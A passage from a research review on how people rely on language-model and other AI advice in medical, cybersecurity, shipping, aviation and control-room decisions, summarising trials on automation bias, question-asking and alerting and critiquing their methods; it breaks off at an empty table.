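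Other tests have found that models recommend too much urgency in some cases and too little in others. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel gave 45 real patients' cases to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. With an ordinary prompt, the models were right 63.3% of the time. Their errors were mostly too cautious, and they recommended self-care in only 13.4% of the cases where it would have been enough. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so this test provides little evidence about dangerous mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, all three models tested on patients' questions about breathing problems sometimes recommended too little urgency and made major safety errors, including GPT-5.5, which did best.

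None of these newer tests involved people using a model to make a decision, so they can't show whether the gap between models and their users has closed. More medical knowledge alone would probably not close it, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had all the facts. Newer models could narrow the gap by asking better questions or by making their main recommendation harder to miss.

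### Everyday tasks

Users can give a model corrections as well as facts. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking a flight, planning a trip and making a credit card payment. A language-model agent, which is a model that can operate other software, wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied how much users took part in the planning and in the execution.

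People who took part could repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, which could improve the results. The traveller from the first section might see that the agent has planned a fifty-minute connection and change it before the agent buys the ticket. But taking part did not help people judge when to trust the outcome. He et al. suggest this was because wrong plans still looked plausible, which would also explain why people might leave a bad plan uncorrected.

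Involvement also demanded a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks the users' changes made the plan worse. He and colleagues therefore recommend adapting how much users are involved to the task and the person. The tasks were simulated, so participants could not lose money or miss a flight, and people with more at stake might check plans more carefully. Even so, the study provides some of the more direct evidence on everyday decisions, and it suggests that more user input helps only when the user can recognise what needs correcting.

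### When more information makes the model worse

Extra information can also lower a model's own performance. In two of the 30 Oxford conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (Yang, Leitner and Burke, 2025) reports a much larger decline on a grid task. Small language models steered a marker to a target, one move at a time, as the researchers added more and more feedback to the prompt.

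These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, the larger of the two models they tested in full:

| What the prompt contained | 5×5 grid | 16×16 grid | 9×9 grid with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description and current position | 98% | 98% | 31% |
| The same, plus step-by-step reasoning, results of earlier moves and rewards | 95% | 79% | 30% |
| All of this, plus the model's summary of its own strategy | 33% | 0% | 0% |
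| No model, random moves | 44% | 11% | 6% |

Adding the results of moves and the rewards to the prompt did little harm on two of the grids but lowered success by 19 points on the large open one. When the researchers added only the model's summary of its own strategy to the basic prompt, success fell to zero on all three grids. The smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, did about as well with the summary as without it on the smallest grid and somewhat worse on the other two.

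In this study, a simulation produced the rewards and the model wrote the summaries. No human decision-maker took part, so the results don't show what happens when a nurse corrects a model's advice. The models were also very small by current standards. The study shows that adding text to a prompt can distract or mislead a model, and that a model's own mistaken account of what it is doing may be especially harmful.

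A similar problem may arise when a user gives the facts over several messages. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models performed much worse when they received information this way than when they received it all at once. A user who mentions a key symptom in the fourth message may therefore get a worse answer than one who mentions it in the first.

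### Getting the model to ask

Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by taking a history. Chatbots could do the same, but by default they rarely do. When Sayres and colleagues had people discuss their own health questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90.1% of the model's first replies contained no question. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested newer models by deleting the second half of the user's last message. In one example, Grok 4.3 answered confidently although the request broke off mid-sentence.

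Automated tests can easily miss this failure. The same paper compared four language-model judges with a panel of the author and two clinicians. The panel found 23 of 50 answers inappropriate, and the judges accepted between 10 and 16 of those.

Sayres and colleagues at Google tried to build a model that asks users questions. In an early trial, one version asked at least four questions before answering. All ten participants answered its questions, and eight preferred it to a version that answered immediately. But in the next trial, in which the questions came with long answers, only one person in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then put the questions and the answers in separate columns. In a trial with 130 people, participants found this version more helpful and better suited to their situation than the ordinary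 model. They had no clear preference for using either one next time, and the study did not measure whether the advice was right.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google study, did measure accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard medical-history questions or with questions the model chose itself. Participants who saw a clinician could report the diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the model's five suggestions.

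All four versions that interviewed the user were more accurate than the one the user led, by about 28% on average. Versions that asked standard questions included the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a simple checklist any clinic could write may work about as well as questions a model chooses during the conversation.

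The evidence has gaps, however. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it. The study also scored the model's list of suggestions, not what people decided to do. In the Oxford experiment, at least half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and an interview doesn't reduce that part of the loss unless it also leads to a clearer answer.

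### Does the model know when to ask?

Answering a question takes the user's time, so a model should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth that time. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let medical models give a diagnosis, request more information or hand the case to a clinician. Given identical evidence, the models chose different actions in 137 of 200 cases. The option to ask kept one model, Qwen, from making some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. Giving Qwen carefully chosen rather than random information had a clearer effect on whether it went on to make a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right.

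You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested the same choice with explicit costs. Seven models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions, and for each one they could answer alone or consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point from either source, but consulting cost points. If q is the model's chance of being right alone, e the expert's accuracy and c the cost, consulting pays only when

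e − c > q.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores 0, and consulting an expert who is right 80% of the time deducts 0.1 points. The model should then consult only when its own chance of being right is below 70%. If consulting deducts 1.5 points, the model should never consult, because even a correct answer from the expert would score −0.5, which is less than the 0 it would score for a wrong answer of its own.

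At that highest cost, the seven models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. They asked more often when they were less confident, as they should, but barely responded to the cost or the expert's accuracy. With no cost, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultations by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Larger models had the problem too. In a wider test of 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 16 consulted the expert more than half the time at the highest cost.

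These models asked too often, whereas ordinary chatbots don't ask often enough. The difference may come from the prompt, because You and colleagues explicitly offered the models an expert to consult and an ordinary chat does not. In both settings, whether a model asks seems to depend only loosely on how useful the answer would be. Needless questions could be as damaging as missing ones if a nurse with twenty patients waiting gets so many that she stops answering. The experiment used quiz questions and artificial penalties, though, so it can't show how often this would happen in a clinic.

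Fine-tuning the models on this kind of choice cut the points they lost through bad decisions by 59% to 87%, but their choices became less consistent across situations in which consulting was worth the same. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the model's decision with a simple rule that compared the expected scores, which gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. A rule that used only the model's average accuracy worked as well as one that used its confidence in each answer. Such a rule is easy to build, but it requires knowing how often the model is right and how often the expert is, and a clinic that rarely learns what happened to its patients may not have either figure.

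## How often do people follow the model when it is wrong?

Physicians who had studied how language models fail still scored about 14 percentage points lower on a diagnostic test when the model's advice contained errors in half of the cases. In an online experiment on choosing a car, all 27 people who received a wrong answer from a language model acted on it. Pathologists using an image-reading program switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only about 7% of their estimates. Part of the gap between these results arises because the first is a drop in test scores, the second a share of people, and the third a share of estimates.

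### The Lahore trial

The research group in Lahore that found the 27.5-point gain from GPT-4o described above later tested the effect of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. As in the earlier trial, all had completed a 20-hour course on language models. They could read or ignore GPT-4o's recommendation for each case and use their normal reference works.

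The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group got sound recommendations, and the other got recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received graded the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

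Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss was about 28 points per flawed case. If they also had no effect on physicians who never consulted the model, the loss among those who did was about 40 points.

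The flawed advice was assigned at random, so the errors very probably caused the drop. Neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the model prevented the drop.

The trial's comparison group had correct advice and no group worked unassisted, so the trial can't show how often wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on this research, incorrectly describes the 14-point gap as a fall "relative to unassisted physicians". A physician who would have missed a diagnosis alone, and also misses it after reading wrong advice, widens the gap although the advice changed nothing. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), gives measuring automation bias as the aim, but the gap combines the harm of being misled with the loss of good advice.

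The trial had no group of physicians working without a model, so it can't show how far the misled physicians fell below their own unaided standard. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well as the others on the three cases where the advice was sound, then by a rough calculation they averaged about 62% on the cases where it was flawed. Trained physicians without a model averaged 43% in an earlier trial by the same research group. But the cases in that trial may have been much harder, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong advice is better than none.

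### Aids that read images

Radiologists showed a similar weakness before language models became common in medicine. In a 2023 mammogram study that Sánchez reviews, they read scans alongside suggestions from a simulated AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. Like the Lahore result, this one compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it has the same limitation.

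In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate, without advice, the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an estimate from a cell-detection program, which is not a language model. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

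In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert moved to the program's side of the 25% line. Twenty-nine of these switches were helpful and 38 (about 7% of all assisted estimates) were harmful. Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes the 25% line could therefore have got more wrong answers with the advice, even though it improved the average estimate.

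For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 estimates each. After these switches, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all images, experts also gave the program's figure somewhat more weight under the countdown. With only 19 harmful switches in each condition, the difference in error size is suggestive at best. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from a backlog of specimens rather than a countdown.

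The study also had no group that judged the images twice without the program. People's visual estimates vary, so an estimate near 25% can move to the other side of that threshold on a second look. Some of the 38 harmful switches and some of the 29 helpful ones may therefore have been unrelated to the advice.

### Checking figures and choosing a car

Two experiments with members of the public show more clearly what people do when checking takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 US crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to "the AI", but the researchers had written them by hand and modelled the wrong ones on common language-model errors. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong.

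Half of the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the others also had to type in the correct one. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. They were right 68% of the time, against 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared after controlling for workers' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more accepting in general. That is a problem mainly where accepting an error does more harm than rejecting something correct, as it usually does for the nurse.

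Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested a real language model on an everyday decision. Ninety online participants chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4. On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the language-model group took roughly half as long.

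For one car in the fifth pair, the model often gave the wrong cargo space because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the language model. Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 made the wrong choice without checking the answer with another query. The other 24 received accurate answers, often because they had asked for the measurements separately or put the question in their own words, and all of them chose correctly.

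Participants rated the two tools as equally reliable, so those who had been misled apparently didn't notice. Similarly, a traveller who gets an outdated train time from a model may not notice the error until she reaches the station.

In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues marked uncertain figures. They used the older GPT-3 because it gave them the probability the model assigned to each figure. Figures with a probability of 50% or less appeared in red, and one group also saw the more probable figures in green. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without marking, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours.

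The marking worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among those who had asked the model to compare both cars in a single query, 15 of 31 people with marked answers asked a useful follow-up question on the difficult pair, compared with two of 19 without marking. More than four in ten people with marked answers still chose the wrong car. The researchers had arranged the test so that the wrong figures would usually have low probabilities. If a model is confidently wrong, the same system colours its error green. The Lahore group has since tested warnings on physicians.

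### Why the rates differ so widely

| Study | Aid | Language model? | How often the advice was wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore trial | GPT-4o's recommendations, some with planted errors | Yes | 3 of 6 cases | Scores 14 points lower than with sound advice |
| Mammogram study | Simulated image reader | No | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20% to 46% correct with wrong suggestions, depending on experience |
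| Rosbach and colleagues | Cell-detection program | No | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Harmful switches in 7% of all assisted estimates |
| Beck and colleagues | Handwritten suggestions | No, but modelled on language-model errors | 4 of 7 figures | 18% to 69% of wrong figures accepted, depending on the error |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Search tool built on GPT-3.5 | Yes | Usually wrong on one task in five, depending on the query | 53% chose wrongly on that task |

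Researchers can describe the same behaviour with very different percentages. Suppose a nurse consults the model on 100 patients and it is wrong about 20 of them. On her own, she would have judged 15 of those 20 correctly. After reading the advice, she switches to the wrong answer for six of the 15, and she stays wrong about the five she would have misjudged on her own. The six harmful switches are 6% of all cases, 30% of the cases with wrong advice, or 40% of the 15 cases in which the advice could have misled her. If a study counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice, the figure is 11 out of 20, or 55%.

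The pathologists' 7% is a share of all cases. It would have been higher if Rosbach and colleagues had counted only the images on which the pathologist was right at first and the program was wrong. In the experiment with medical exam questions described earlier, harmful switches were also a larger share of such cases than of all answers.

The total damage also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If each wrong recommendation lowers the score on that case by 28 points, as in the Lahore estimate, a model that is wrong in half of cases lowers the average score by 14 points, and one that is wrong in a tenth of cases lowers it by 2.8. This assumes that people trust both models equally, which may not hold if frequent errors make them suspicious. Beck and colleagues tested something close to this by making the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no measurable difference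 in how people handled the next seven. But ten suggestions are few, and someone who has seen a model succeed hundreds of times may be less alert.

In the same experiment, how often workers caught an error depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake or an invented value and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. In one table, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing why required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it. People who can't check an answer may therefore accept a wrong one or reject a correct one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an aid more often as its output becomes harder to check.

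NEJM Clinician suggests another cause, which it calls a "fluency trap" for physicians. A language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as smoothly as a right one, which removes a cue people use to judge human advice. The idea is plausible, but Sánchez treats it as untested, and none of these experiments compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same mistake. Fluency can't be the whole explanation, because the mammogram readers followed wrong suggestions that came without any persuasive prose. Presentation does matter, though, since colouring the figures in the search experiment changed people's decisions even though the wording stayed the same.

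### Do lay participants inflate the effect?

Many experiments on automation bias recruit people online to do unfamiliar work for a small fee. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue that these conditions may account for much of the bias. Their survey covers AI systems that explain their recommendations, and most of these systems are not language models. They found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not.

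Five of the studies that found bias used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their usual work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. These add up to ten studies, although the survey counts nine. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people with no reason to do a task well may do the minimum, which often means accepting whatever the AI suggests.

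The Lahore trial is hard to reconcile with the stronger form of this claim. Its participants were licensed physicians making diagnoses, and they still lost about 14 points even though their course had taught them to evaluate a model's output. The most experienced mammogram readers were also doing familiar work, and they were right less than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Clinicians have also accepted a computer's errors in real care, which weakens the objection that the survey's physicians, too, had little reason to be careful because no patient's health depended on their answers. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The computer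 read heart tracings and was not a language model, but the clinicians were experts treating real patients.

Beck and colleagues' results also count against an explanation based on incentives alone. They offered half of their crowdworkers a 75 pence bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. It made no meaningful difference, but the bonus was small and few workers could expect to win it. Workers' attitudes mattered more. Those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

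Other evidence is closer to what Ziadeh and Knoche would expect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had a language model's help from the notes of those who did not, so the physicians apparently did not copy the model's assessments. But nobody planted errors in this trial. Physicians who take little from a model also miss what it gets right. The Kenyan clinical officers described earlier, for example, often ignored sound red alerts.

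More experienced people seem to rely on the model less. The least experienced mammogram readers were about 60 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, while the gap for the most experienced was about 37 points. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists gave the program's figures less weight, although that would lead them to discount good advice as well as bad. Second-year medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) did not reliably distinguish a chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful one.

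Studies of lay participants therefore probably overstate automation bias among experts, but experts are still vulnerable to it. The size of the difference is hard to estimate because the studies also differed in their tasks, aids and measures. A fair comparison would give experts and lay people the same advice on the same cases, and also measure how each group does without the advice. The nurse falls somewhere between the two groups, since she has clinical training but may know little about the rare infection she is asking about.

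### When the model leaves something out

Almost all of these experiments measured errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong answer. Errors of omission, in which people miss something the model didn't mention, are harder to study because every statement in the advice may be true. If a nurse asks only about a painkiller and gets the right dose, the model's answer will count as correct even if she then misses the patient's meningitis.

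The clearest evidence comes from aids other than language models. In Skitka's flight experiment, students with an alerting system missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. Sánchez cites small or non-randomised studies in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer. Ziadeh and Knoche describe a likely reason. People get tired when they search through images or long texts, and some then look only at the parts the AI has highlighted.

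*Black Box Warning* predicted that language models would cause errors of both omission and commission in clinical work, but the language-model trials described here did not measure the two separately. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged how officers had responded to red alerts, so their review would not include an officer who relaxed after a green signal and overlooked a problem.

An experiment on omission would need cases with a danger that the model's answer does not mention. Researchers could compare how often people notice the danger after reading the answer and without using a model. They would also have to let participants write their own questions, because a narrow question can produce an incomplete answer even from a model that can identify the danger.

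## What is known about safety-critical work outside medicine?

Most of the measured evidence outside medicine comes from cybersecurity, where people also did worse with AI advice than without it when the advice was wrong. Professional analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts on suspicious emails missed 46% of the dangerous ones it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without the agent missed 17% of them. In shipping, researchers studied a language model in daily use but did not measure whether the decisions were right. Research on aviation and air traffic control consists mostly of small simulator studies and tests of models without people.

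### Dangerous emails that an AI agent had cleared

Employees of large companies report suspicious emails to a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks. Analysts there pick out the phishing emails, which try to trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. In a sample of emails reported by Microsoft employees, only about 12% were malicious.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's own trial of an agent that labels each reported email malicious or not and briefly explains why. Bono doesn't name the model, but the written explanations suggest it is a language model. Of the 167 professional analysts, 52 worked without the agent and 56 saw its verdicts and explanations. The other 59 received the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but didn't know about the agent.

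Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had made no mistakes on the original sample, so Bono planted two mistakes per analyst: a harmless email labelled malicious and a malicious one labelled harmless, each with a plausible explanation. The analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that "malicious" labels were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" labels about 95%.

| Email | Agent's label | Analysts right, with the agent's verdicts | Analysts right, without the agent |
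|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 83% |

The differences are statistically clear only for emails the agent labelled harmless. Analysts deferred to the agent mainly on these emails, and "harmless" was also the label they had most reason to trust. Their reliance was therefore close to calibrated, but they still missed far more of the threats that the agent wrongly labelled harmless. Each analyst saw only one such threat, so the 46% who missed it were about 26 people.

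These misses resemble errors of omission, because the analysts overlooked a threat that the agent had not flagged. But the agent had labelled the email harmless, so the analysts were following wrong advice too. The language-model trials in medicine did not measure errors of omission separately.

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never look at the emails it clears. Analysts caught just over half of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared, but Bono defends skipping cleared emails because analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. If the agent wrongly clears 20 of every 100 malicious emails, then at the trial's rates, analysts who review everything would catch about 80, with or without the agent's verdicts, while those who see only the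 flagged emails would catch about 70. Bono found no statistically significant difference between unaided analysts and this shortcut, but a company that saves time this way may miss more attacks.

### Security decisions by students and other non-experts

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with 10 who could use any language model. All had backgrounds in cybersecurity. They answered questions like those in an entry-level certification exam, with tasks such as spotting phishing emails, ranking passwords by strength and choosing a response to suspicious log entries.

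Pekaric and colleagues report the largest gap on a legitimate email, which 18% of the unaided students and 88% of those using a language model recognised as harmless. Students with a model also ranked the passwords more accurately. Results on the hardest tasks were mixed. On one question about choosing a defence, several students with a model picked the wrong one. The researchers also write that model users often misapplied redundancy (keeping spare systems and copies of data), but their chart shows all of those users matching it to ransomware, a use the researchers describe as suitable.

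Among students with a model, those who rated themselves as more resilient to stress scored much higher overall, with a correlation of 0.86. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that resilient people make better use of a model's advice. But the correlation is based on differences of a point or two, because the ten students' resilience scores had a standard deviation of only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the groups or test the models alone. The study provides weak evidence of a gain on routine questions and little evidence about hard ones.

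Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, did test the models alone. They had 34 people judge emails with help from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. A second group of 24 people, who had computer science backgrounds but were not professional analysts, looked for intrusions in network traffic with help from GPT-4. The scores below combine false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect.

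| Task | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

In both phishing and intrusion detection, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Physicians working with a strong model have rarely done so. Each model made only one kind of error, which people could correct for. Llama caught every phishing email but flagged many harmless ones, while GPT-4 raised no false alarms but missed half of the intrusions. However, the tests used only six emails and four traffic samples, so one different answer would have changed a model's score considerably. Participants also did the intrusion task alone before doing it with the model, so practice may explain part of their improvement on that task.

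Tariq and colleagues counted 28 cases in which people switched from a wrong answer to a right one, eight in which they switched from right to wrong, and 14 in which they kept a wrong answer despite right advice. In the phishing task, the odds that people followed the advice were nearly five times as high when the model sounded certain. The researchers didn't vary the wording at random, though, so the model may have sounded certain mainly about the easier emails.

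### What analysts ask for at work

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports a ten-month field study in which 45 security analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, mostly to make sense of data and build context. The *AI cybersecurity study* from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that only 4% of analysts' requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. Analysts who ask for evidence may be less exposed to a wrong verdict, but a summary can still leave out important details. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often did so.

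*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for reports and other repetitive work but rejected them for detecting and analysing attacks. They had worried mainly about false alarms but now feared that relying too much on the models would lead them to miss real attacks. Neither the interviews nor the usage figures above show whether analysts decided correctly, but Microsoft's trial suggests that the fear of relying too much on the models is reasonable.

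### Draft replies to questions about ships

DNV, a company that certifies ships, runs a help desk for the people who manage them. A manager might write that a ship's radar has failed and ask what to do before the next port. *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts* (Bach, Babic and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when DNV gave the experts who answer such questions an optional button that generates a draft reply. The system searches 600,000 past cases for the three most similar and passes them, with the new question, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which writes the draft. The expert then edits or discards it. For ships in service, DNV promises an answer within 24 hours, so the experts usually have time to ask a colleague.

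Of the 198 experts invited to a survey, 74 answered, and 51 of those had used the drafts. Among these users, 86% disagreed that the drafts were accurate and 71% said they changed them extensively, yet 78% intended to keep using them. Nearly all consulted colleagues as often as before. The drafts were probably poor partly because the system could not read attached documents, so even if the ship's manager had supplied all the facts, the model received only some of them.

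The researchers also compared 2,306 drafts with the replies that experts eventually sent. The median similarity in meaning was 0.53, where 1 is the closest match. The scores formed two clusters, one of moderately similar pairs and one of pairs with little in common. Bach and colleagues treat similarity as a rough sign that a draft was useful. But an expert who accepts a wrong draft also sends a similar reply, and nobody checked whether the replies were right. The comparison left out 4,647 cases with more than one draft, in which experts may have asked for another because the first was poor.

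The study shows that experts with hours to spare will rewrite text they consider unreliable. They might be less careful with a newer model whose drafts were nearly always right.

### Cockpits, control towers and military staff

Pilots in an emergency may have only seconds or minutes to act. Hickman (2026) describes an AI aid from Stanford that finds relevant information quickly. US Air Force test pilots tried it in a simulator and a Learjet. *LeRAAT* (2025) presents a language model that advises pilots in a flight simulator and reports an initial evaluation by professionals. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), eight pilots flew a virtual-reality task while a language model chose how to present instructions the researchers had written beforehand. Trials this small can reveal design problems, but they can't reliably measure how often decisions are wrong.

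*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language models on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, without pilots. The models left out steps across repeated runs, which gives reason for caution.

Air traffic controllers already have tools that predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tools don't suggest what to do. In that study, instructors graded two experimental programs, neither of them a language model, on exercises for trainee controllers. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models in the controller's role and found that they often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. A worked example made eight of the nine sound more like a human controller but did not improve their scores from an automated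 judge. The paper advises keeping current models out of the control loop and proposes uses such as drafting routine messages. No controller in either study made decisions with a model's help, so neither study tested how a model's advice affects human decisions.

For military work, the closest evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 1,592 members of the public. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be of all trials, not just those with wrong advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The advice came from an AI decision support system, which may not have been a language model, and the cadets were not doing staff work. We found no human trial of language-model advice to military staff, emergency dispatchers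 or industrial control-room operators, though some may exist. A CSIRO researcher mentions emergency response only as a possible future use.

### An assistant that chose which alerts to shorten

Control-room operators may have to deal with several alarms at once. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) studied this in *Must AI Spell It Out?* with 114 people recruited online, who watched 24 changing numbers describing four simulated delivery drones. In each 17-second scene, three or four readings became critical and participants had to click on them. A briefing beforehand covered about either 75% or 30% of the coming problems.

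Everyone had an assistant that gave spoken alerts within a limited speaking time. For one group, the assistant announced each problem in full as it arose, for example "drone 3, battery low", until its time ran out. For the other, a planning program chose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. Neither assistant was a language model. The planner used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how speakers choose words by predicting what a listener will understand.

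For a single alert, the basic calculation is

value of a message = log L(p | u) − C(u),

where L(p | u) is the probability that the listener will link message u to the right problem p, and C(u) is the cost of the message, mainly the time it takes to say. Suppose a briefed listener would be 90% sure that "battery low" meant drone 3. Naming the drone would raise the logarithm from −0.11 to 0, which may not be worth the extra second. A listener who thought all four drones equally likely would be only 25% sure, and naming the drone would raise it from −1.39 to 0. The planner extended this reasoning to a whole series of alerts, so time saved on an expected problem could go to an unexpected one.

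Participants with the planner responded correctly to 85.8% of critical problems, compared with 78.5% for those with the ordinary assistant. Most of the gain came in scenes with sparse briefings, where the figures were 86.0% and 74.5%. After fuller briefings they were 85.7% and 82.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants who "knew least" in some scenes were the same people who received fuller briefings in others, so the result does not show that novices gain more than experts.

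They gained most in those scenes because there were more problems they did not expect. The planner alerted people to 94% of the problems missing from their briefings, while the ordinary assistant alerted them to 38%. The ordinary assistant used much of its time on problems people already knew about and had none left for those that arose late. The shorter alerts caused little confusion. Participants identified a correct problem after 95.3% of them, compared with 97.9% of the full ones.

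Participants never learned their scores, so the gain didn't depend on outcome feedback. But the planner never gave a false alert, and it had a good estimate of what each person knew because the researchers had written the briefings. A language model advising a nurse has neither advantage. The experiment also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show how much either assistant helped overall.

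### How soon a mistake becomes known

None of these studies measured how soon people learn whether a decision was right, so the last column below is an estimate based on the nature of the work. Most of the decision times are estimated the same way.

| Work | What the model does | Who checks it | Time to decide | When a mistake is likely to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
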